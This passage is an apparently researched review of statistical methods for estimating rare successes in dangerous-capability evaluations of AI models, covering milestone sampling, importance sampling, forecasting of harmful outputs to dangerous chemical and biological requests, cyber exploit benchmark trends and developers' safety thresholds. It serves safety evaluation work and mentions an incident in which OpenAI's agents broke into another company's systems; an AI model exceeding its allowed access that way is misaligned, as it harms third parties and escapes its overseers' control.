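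Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 completed none. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the chance that all three went to Mythos Preview would be 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or 10.5%. The two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.21, because it also counts the equally likely case in which all three went to Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it is also no reason to think that the models are equally good.

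### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds on a task 0.1% or 1% of the time. One option is to make 299 attempts and conclude that the rate is 0.1% if they all fail and 1% otherwise. This test would misclassify a model with a 1% rate only 5% of the time, but it would misclassify a model with a 0.1% rate 26% of the time, because at least one attempt would succeed. Keeping both errors below 5% requires about 630 attempts, with the evaluator concluding that the rate is 1% if at least three succeed.

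Comparing two models takes more attempts, because both rates are unknown. If the true rates are 0.1% and 1%, each model needs about 1,100 attempts for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference (p below 0.05). At $10 per attempt, testing both models on one task would cost about $22,000.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of successes. Ten successes are enough to estimate the rate to within about a factor of two in either direction. At a rate of 0.1%, getting ten successes would take around 10,000 attempts.

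### More attempts or more tasks

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of ten tasks and fails all 1,000. Its average success rate on those ten tasks is probably below 0.3%. But the evaluator usually wants to know about the whole field the tasks came from, and the 1,000 attempts can be little more informative about that than ten would be. If the model reliably solved a fifth of all tasks in the field, a random selection of ten would include none of them 11% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the share of tasks the model reliably solves is 26%, however often it tries each one.

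One attempt at each of a thousand different tasks would support the 0.3% figure for the whole field, but would show almost nothing about any single task. Even the field-wide figure assumes that the tasks were picked at random, and benchmark designers usually choose tasks they find interesting or can grade easily.

Testing a harmful request once can also miss rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most probable text, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one wording is a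 poor guide to what users will see.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Direct sampling is inefficient partly because most attempts fail early and provide no data on the later steps. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the model from a prepared state at each milestone, measures how often it reaches the next one, and multiplies these rates.

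If a model passes each of four milestones one time in ten, its overall success rate is one in 10,000. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the estimate of that overall rate would typically be off by about 60%. It would take around 25,000 complete attempts to get the same precision.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They made 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone. When a complete attempt counted as a success only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were good, and the measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

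The estimates were too low because the models could reach the answer by routes that the milestones left out. In a safety evaluation, underestimating a success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the error is probably larger on open-ended tasks.

Phuong and colleagues had two fallbacks for milestones that the model never passed. In the first, the model proposes several actions at each step, ordered from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first useful one. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i+1)). Even picking the top action halves the estimate, so a model that made ten easy choices perfectly would get an estimate of one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated the success rate on every task and that its estimates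 correlated little with the true rates.

The other fallback is to write out a correct solution and calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. This takes little compute, but it gives only a lower bound on the success rate, often one too low to be useful, because it counts just one of many ways to succeed. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a 90% probability, the whole solution has a probability below one in a billion, even if the model always solves the task, usually in other words.

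### When every milestone attempt fails

On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at all four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what such a record can rule out. The answer depends on what a failure costs. Let B be the number of attempts at single milestones that the model can make, and p its small chance of passing each one. The chance of completing the whole task is roughly:

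- B × p⁴ if every failure sends the model back to the start
- (B × p)⁴ / 24 if the model keeps the milestones it has passed

With 97.5% confidence, the Gemini record supports the claim that 185 attempts together have at most a 1% chance of completion in the first case. In the second case, it supports that claim for only ten attempts. To show that a million attempts have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing four milestones, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in the first case and 16 million in the second. The second case is probably closer to most cyber ranges, because an intruder on an undefended network usually keeps the access they gain.

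Both calculations assume that no route bypasses the milestones, that the model does at least as well from the prepared states as from those it would reach itself, and that no hidden common cause links the attempts. The last assumption is easy to violate. If success at two steps depends only on recalling the same fact, and the model recalls it in 10% of sessions, it completes both steps in 10% of sessions, but multiplying the two rates gives 1%.

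### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The evaluator alters the model so that the rare outcome becomes common, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each success:

weight = original model's probability of the output / altered model's probability of the output

The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. If the altered model produces harmful answers 1,000 times as often as the original, each harmful answer counts as a thousandth of a success. Fifty harmful answers in 500 samples would give an estimate of one in 10,000.

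*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied the idea to very small models by changing the inputs instead of the model. Importance sampling beat direct sampling for outputs rarer than one in 100,000, but it often returned zero when its search found no triggering input. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

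Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained altered versions of two small models and estimated rates down to one in a billion. For their simplest kind of event, at rates below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from an altered GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate on average.

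An altered model can also miss the main way the original succeeds. Most samples will then give an estimate that is too low, and nothing in them will reveal the problem. Whether a low estimate is worse than a high one depends on the decision. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared two methods on small models. The paper's own method was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

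Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physical simulation, as a better way to estimate agents' success rates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to generated text. Like the milestone method, the technique concentrates effort on partial progress, but it doesn't require a fixed route.

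The method might begin with 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 1/100. At regular intervals, it sorts them into groups by how likely each seems to lead to the rare event. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. A response with a weight of 1/100 might become ten copies with a weight of 1/1,000 each, and the original model then continues each copy separately. The estimated rate is the total weight of the responses that produced the event.

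Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the responses are grouped. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but it doesn't exclude successes reached by an unexpected route.

### Extrapolating pass@k

An evaluator who can run only ten attempts per task may want to predict pass@1,000. The usual shortcut is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through the points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) shows that this method often predicts success rates above 100%. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the pattern at small k may not continue at larger k.

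They instead assume that success rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit this distribution to the number of successes on each task and calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. They also give the next attempt to whichever task has the fewest successes, because pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on tasks with rates near zero, as the power-law results showed. This method predicted pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts better than earlier methods on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They could not check rates below one in 10,000, because they had only 10,000 attempts per problem.

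A beta distribution gives zero probability to a task being impossible, so the predicted curve always climbs towards 100%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, solving 50 of them every time and the other 50 never. Pass@1,000 is 50% if those other 50 tasks are impossible, but 82% if each has a success rate of 0.1%. Even with a 0.1% success rate, the model would fail all 500 attempts at those tasks 61% of the time, so the same data would often fit both cases.

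### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across different queries instead of repeated attempts at one. If 1,000 harmful requests have failed, how likely is the most effective of 100,000 similar ones to work? Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the future ones, and measure the probability p that each produces the harmful output.
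2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the shares. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for one common type of distribution.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

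On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the highest probability should be about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured p as the model's probability of producing one fixed sentence or keyword. This is fast but misses other wordings, as using a known solution does.

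The forecast for the most effective query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 50, so some errors must have been much larger. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time. For the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

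The forecasts depend on ten data points and assume that future queries come from the same source, which is no longer true when an attacker adapts to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured, far short of the billions that popular models receive.

In principle, an evaluator could use this method for exploits by treating each program as a query and the model's success rate on it as p. But a short list of known sentences can't stand in for a working exploit, so the evaluator would have to measure p by repeated attempts. At $10 per attempt, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 programs would cost $1 million.

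### Missing the moment a threshold is crossed

A dangerous-capability threshold gives no protection if evaluators don't notice that a model has crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how gaps between tests cause delays. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators report the highest level that any test detects. Test sensitivity is the rate at which tests detect danger at each point on the scale. If the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y,

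chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − exp(−total test sensitivity between y* and y)

The chance that evaluators detect the crossing is zero at the threshold itself. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per unit of danger, it would be 39% when the model is one unit past the threshold, 63% at two units and 95% at six. If evaluators have no tests for some range above the threshold, the chance doesn't rise while the model moves through that range. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing money between tests near the current frontier and more severe ones.

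The model leaves out false alarms, so its estimates of danger can only be too low. Nobody has good measurements of test sensitivity for real evaluations. The model is therefore more useful for understanding why gaps cause delays than for predicting how long the delays will last.

Too few attempts can delay detection even when the right test exists. Suppose four successive models have success rates of 1%, 3%, 8% and 20% on a severe task, and evaluators respond to the first success they see. With ten attempts per model, the evaluators would miss all of the first three models 29% of the time. With 100 attempts per model, they would catch the first model 63% of the time, and at least one of the first two 98% of the time.

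Evaluators who can't run 100 attempts at every task have to choose which tasks to sample more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies whether a few initial attempts, together with similarities between prompts, can show which unresolved prompts deserve more sampling. For dangerous capabilities, it would also make sense to favour the tasks where a single success would do the most harm.

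### What suits expensive agent attempts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Most of its methods estimate the chance of a particular output in a fairly short text, whereas an attempt at a cyber range can use millions of tokens and cost hundreds of dollars. Importance sampling looks unsuitable for such long attempts because the weight of each attempt is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. If the altered model's probabilities were just 1% higher at each of 10,000 tokens, the weight would be off by a factor of about 10^43. It also needs exact token probabilities from both models, which outside evaluators often can't get.

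Direct attempts remain the most trustworthy option, as long as evaluators report the interval along with the rate. Milestones can show where a model gets stuck, but evaluators should check them against some complete attempts graded only on the outcome. Weighted ensemble sampling may be the best prospect for rates below about 1%. An evaluator could save the state of a simulated network partway through an attack, copy it, and let the model continue from each copy. This would need a reasonable measure of progress and a network that takes little compute to copy. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on text.

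None of these methods can estimate the success rate of a step that the model never passes. If a model passes three steps half the time each and fails the fourth in all 300 attempts, its estimated overall success rate is zero, with an upper bound of about 0.1%. The true rate could be just below that or one in a trillion. More attempts would help an attacker in the first case, but in the second the attacker needs a better tool, a hint or a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so no curve fitted to its failures could have predicted that GPT-6 Astra would solve it in every completed run.

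## Whether the jump is real or an effect of the scale

A rise from no successes to success in every run looks like a leap in ability. Sceptics reply that the scoring can create such leaps. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's underlying ability improves smoothly as developers build larger and better models.
2. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit until every part of an answer is right, which turns smooth improvement into a sudden rise.
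3. The sudden rise therefore comes from the metric and not from a sudden change in the model.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument became well known through a debate about "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and small ones lack. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) traces the debate to BIG-bench, a benchmark of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled in 2022. On most tasks, scores rose steadily with model size, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. GPT-3, for example, suddenly became able to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters.

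Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the scoring. As models grow, their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, usually falls smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then roughly:

accuracy = (chance that one token is right)^L = e^(−L × loss)

For a five-token answer, halving the per-token loss from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of getting each token right from 37% to 61%, but it raises the chance of getting all five right from 0.7% to 8%. The number of completed 32-step attacks rises much faster than the average number of steps completed because the chances of success at each step multiply in the same way.

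Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many tokens needed correcting, and the jumps became smooth curves. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created "emergence" in simple image models by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

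"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also attributes apparent jumps to a shortage of test data. When the researchers generated more arithmetic problems, small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic turned out to have low but above-chance accuracy. An evaluator who records zero successes in ten attempts at a severe task may also have too few attempts to detect a low success rate.

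Later work suggests that some emergent abilities are not mirages, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all of them are. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even under metrics that give credit for assigning more probability to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

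Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on the test used. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not have counted as emergent under the criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that dramatic jumps are rare, and that on most tasks with reported emergence the jump is no more than 50 percentage points. Measured in percentage points, a rise in the rate of working exploits from 0.2% to 6% would hardly count as a jump.

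### When only full success counts

Another reply is that the jump matters even if ability improves smoothly. Wei, who helped define emergent abilities, argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks people want an exact answer. If you ask for 15 + 23, you want 38, and partial credit for 37 isn't much use. Wei adds that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the jump, but says he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

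Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that many real tasks require several things to go right together, so their success rates show the same sharp rise.

This reply is especially strong for exploits. A nearly complete exploit doesn't give an attacker nearly complete control, because the program either runs the attacker's code or doesn't. That threshold exists however the evaluator scores the attempt. Some other harms come in degrees. An attack that stops halfway through a network may still expose valuable data, though the harm needn't be proportional to the number of steps completed.

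So the third step of the sceptical argument treats two claims as one. Smooth progress in ability would show that the model did not change suddenly, but the danger could still have risen suddenly.

### Measuring the gain in log-odds

On CyberGym and ExploitGym, Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by the same 16 points, but its success rate rose by a quarter on one and tenfold on the other. A sceptic could fairly object that ratios always look dramatic near zero. Forecasters often use a scale that treats both ends alike, called log-odds:

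log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success.

| Success rate | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6.9 | −4.6 | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

A tenfold rise in a success rate near zero adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of success, as does cutting the failure rate to a tenth when the success rate is near 100%.

The log-odds scale suits forecasting because benchmark scores can't pass 100%. A straight line through raw scores eventually predicts impossible values. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A raw score follows this kind of curve when its log-odds rise at a constant rate, so forecasters can fit a straight line to the log-odds and convert its predictions back into scores.

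Some tasks are probably unsolvable, so the last column below repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's assumed ceilings of 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds | Gain with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, as first reported | 67% | 83% | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| CyberGym, Opus 4.6 revised | 73.8% | 83% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| ExploitGym | 1.7% | 17.5% | 2.5 | 2.6 |

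The gain on exploits is still much larger, so it isn't just the result of dividing by a small number. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The rough 95% intervals are 2.0 to 3.1 for the ExploitGym gain and 0.7 to 1.05 for the CyberGym gain of 0.88.

The assumed ceiling could still change the answer, because log-odds are very sensitive to it when a model scores close to it. Epoch AI suspects that 95% is too high for CyberGym. If the real maximum were about 85%, Mythos Preview would have solved nearly everything solvable, and its log-odds gain there would be about as large as on ExploitGym.

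The size of the jump also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. The tenfold figure compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, so it describes progress at Anthropic, but Opus 4.6 was not the best earlier model at developing exploits. In *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited 54 of the 898 flaws, or 6.0%. Measured from GPT-5.4, Mythos Preview's gain is 1.2, and its success rate is about three times as high. This comparison is rougher because the two models used different harnesses, but it is more relevant to someone tracking the whole field.

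A larger gain in log-odds also doesn't prove that exploit skill improved separately from everything else. Some benchmarks are steeper than others, meaning that the same improvement in ability raises their log-odds more. If ExploitGym is three times as steep as CyberGym, perhaps because an exploit needs more things to go right, a single improvement in ability could explain both results. Testing this would require results from several generations of models on both benchmarks.

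Log-odds also cannot reveal a jump that an average has already hidden. In the earlier example with 90 ordinary and ten severe tasks, the log-odds of success rose by 3.5 for the severe group but by only 0.10 for the aggregate score. Log-odds are undefined at a success rate of zero, so forecasters cannot fit a trend to a series of models that never succeeded.

### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

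In 2026, two analyses of public data reached very different answers. Both expressed the result in months ahead of the trend. On a single benchmark, this is:

months ahead = (log-odds reached − log-odds the trend predicts) / monthly rise in the trend

*How good is Mythos?*, published in May by the newsletter Point Estimate, fitted straight lines to the log-odds of the best scores on CyberGym and tests from AISI and Microsoft before Mythos Preview, then pooled the results. Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even at the 90th percentile of the uncertainty range, Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead.

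CyberGym was the strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, and was almost exactly on the trend line. It was also on the line in Microsoft's CTI-REALM, which tests defensive work. In AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt. The author called the estimates very rough and noted that Mythos Preview was dated by its announcement and the other models by their general release. This makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it would if all the models were dated the same way.

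Epoch AI's June analysis produced the much larger estimate mentioned earlier. Its index of about fifteen benchmarks, the Cyber-ECI, is a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index gives each model one ability value, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, chosen to best fit all the available scores. This lets evaluators compare models tested on different benchmarks.

| | Point Estimate (May) | Epoch AI (June) |
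|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.75 months ahead | 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.36 months ahead | 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5) |
| How it combined results | Median across benchmarks | One ability value per model |
| Newer exploit benchmarks | Not included | ExploitGym and ExploitBench |

The estimates for GPT-5.5 are compatible, given their uncertainty. The real disagreement is about Mythos Preview, and there are several reasons for it.

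The analyses did not cover quite the same model. AISI's first results came from the early, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5. Point Estimate reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower, which was true until AISI reported its results for the later checkpoint.

The tests had also changed. Point Estimate treated CyberGym as unsaturated because Mythos Preview scored 17 points below 100%, but Epoch AI thought most of that gap came from the benchmark itself. Epoch AI could also use ExploitGym and ExploitBench, where top scores were still well below the maximum.

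The tests also measured different skills. Point Estimate relied heavily on reproducing crashes, solving puzzles and detecting attacks, while most of Epoch AI's benchmarks test whether a model can build exploits. Epoch AI found no clear evidence of a similar jump in the ability to discover flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

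The pooling method probably widened the gap. A median barely responds to one extreme result. If a model were 0, 1, 1 and 12 months ahead on four tests, its median lead would be one month and its mean lead 3.5 months. An index that fits one ability value to every score responds more to a large jump on a few tests. Neither method is wrong, but a median can easily miss a jump confined to one skill.

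Epoch AI's estimate seems the better guide to exploit development, since it used the stronger checkpoint and tests on which scores could still rise. The seven-month figure is still uncertain because ExploitGym's published comparison covers only seven models, which gives little history for judging a normal rate of progress. The index also mixes single-attempt scores with pass@8 and pass@16.

Epoch AI's index omitted the Cooling Tower completions, and Point Estimate's analysis also left out some of the rarest successes. Point Estimate could not fit a trend to full completions of The Last Ones because no older model had any.

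AISI could not tell whether the two models' lead over its time-horizon trend was an isolated break or the start of faster progress. It had also shortened its estimate of the trend's doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February, so a model far ahead of the earlier trend could be much closer to the later one.

### Does ability have a natural scale?

Estimates of general ability depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index put Mythos Preview about five to seven months ahead of the trend for earlier Claude models. Point Estimate reconstructed the public version and got one to two months, depending on which benchmarks were included. On SWE-bench Verified alone the figure was ten months, largely because scores had barely moved for nearly a year, so even a modest gain equaled many months of progress at the earlier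 rate.

According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 index points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. These rates show that ability is growing more than twice as fast only if a point always represents the same amount of ability. Benchmark scores can't establish that, even if everyone agrees on which benchmarks to use.

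The index's basic formula shows why. If C is a model's ability, D a benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness, then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose four successive models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress is perfectly steady. Now define a new measure of ability, A = e^C, and a new measure of difficulty, B = e^D. The formula becomes:

score = A^a / (A^a + B^a)

On the new scale, the predicted scores are exactly the same, but the four models have abilities of 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. The last improvement is larger than the first three models' abilities combined. Progress is steady on the original scale but accelerates sharply on the new one, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

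Time horizons have the same ambiguity. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every few months, the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and an increasingly steep curve on a linear one.

Forecasters still have a good reason to prefer a scale on which past progress was steady, since a straight line is easy to extend and test against later models. But a scale's usefulness for prediction doesn't mean that equal distances on it represent equal amounts of ability.

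Some comparisons depend only on the order of the models. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Stretching the scale would not change this lag, which depends only on when a closed model first reached the same level. The figure "seven months ahead of trend" is more sensitive to the scale, because it requires extending a line beyond the existing data, and a line that is straight on one scale curves on another. Both figures still depend on the benchmarks in the index.

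If no scale for general ability is more correct than the others, the size of a jump should be stated in units tied to a consequence, such as working exploits per hundred attempts, completed attacks or dollars per success. These units have a real zero and meaningful ratios, so a doubling of working exploits for the same money is a doubling on any view of how to measure ability.

In November, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, using patches that had not yet reached users. A software company can compare that cost with what an attacker would gain and decide how quickly to release patches, which would be hard to do from an estimate such as "six to seven months behind".

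Units of this kind don't measure a model's ability alone, because prices, defences and effort also affect them. Epoch AI counted around 2,500 serious software vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities matters to defenders, but more spending on the search for them may again explain part of the rise.

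### Steady progress and sudden danger

Suppose a new model is better than the old one by the same amount on every task, with ten times the odds of success. Every task gains 2.3 in log-odds:

| Type of task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 98.9% |
| Moderate | 50% | 91% |
| Hard | 10% | 53% |
| Severe | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A benchmark of mostly easy tasks would rise by about nine points while rare successes became ten times as common, but neither change would be a jump on the log-odds scale. A large rise in rare success is therefore compatible with steady progress, and evidence of steady progress is no reason to dismiss that rise.

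Mythos Preview's exploits worked, and earlier models had produced far fewer, so the result was not an artefact of scoring. There is good evidence that the model was ahead of the trend in exploit development, but not for exactly how many months ahead. There is much less evidence of a similar leap in finding flaws, and how far ahead it was in general ability depends on the index used. None of the evidence requires a sudden change inside the model.

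If progress on a severe task is steady in log-odds, evaluators could anticipate the danger, but only by measuring success rates while they are still tiny. For example, if a model succeeds 0.1% of the time and the log-odds of success rise by 0.4 a month, its successors would reach 1% in about six months and 10% in about a year.

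## What dangerous-capability thresholds rest on today

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A threshold in these frameworks usually describes in words what a model would enable someone to do. Developers choose their own tests to decide whether a model fits that description. Two developers could adopt the same threshold and reach different verdicts on the same model if one gave it a single attempt at each task and the other gave it a hundred.

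### What the cyber thresholds describe

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the main developers' cyber thresholds. The table paraphrases some of them. None of the descriptions specifies a measure, so the last column gives the one that seems to fit each best.

| Developer | The model… | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | full completions, working exploits |
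| OpenAI ("Critical") | can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | number of hardened systems exploited at least once |
| Google (version 3.0) | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | success rate times harm, compared with attackers who lack the model |
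| Meta | finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | success rate per attempt, or pass^k |
| Magic | cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | expected cost per success |

A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts arguably "can" develop an exploit, which is all OpenAI's wording requires, but it doesn't do so reliably, as Meta's wording requires. Magic, which builds AI programming tools, is unusually specific. One of its conditions is that a talented attacker with undergraduate-level skills, three months and $1 million of computation would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. If "substantial" means 50% and the attacker can retry freely, the expected cost per success is about $1.4 million, which an evaluator could at least try to measure. Google's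 "sufficient uplift", meaning extra help beyond what attackers already have, leaves much more to judgement.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" but assigned it no risk level. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. The policy sets no success rate, number of attempts or token budget for the tests behind these thresholds, and explains that Anthropic can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one.

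Anthropic tried to be more specific in earlier versions. The first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) could reach a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N (keeping the best of several attempts). It dropped the fixed margin and the predefined tests, on the grounds that such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. The saturation of Cybench showed that both problems are real, but without predefined tests, outsiders can't tell in advance what result would change the company's behaviour.

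### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. By late 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, the second-highest cybersecurity level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

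Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top level, Critical capability. OpenAI based this on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. Although benchmarking was still under way, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

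Acting when danger can't be ruled out is a sensible way to handle rare successes, because a run of failures rules out so little, but it can delay training and require extra computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, prompted partly by the preliminary evidence about Astra and partly by an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it watches. A developer that responded this way to every lucky run would soon be under pressure to stop doing so.

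On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The most relevant evidence came from expert-led tests. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. The benchmark results were less direct evidence, because ExploitBench uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. However, Astra did discover and use two new flaws while attempting the newer V8 tasks.

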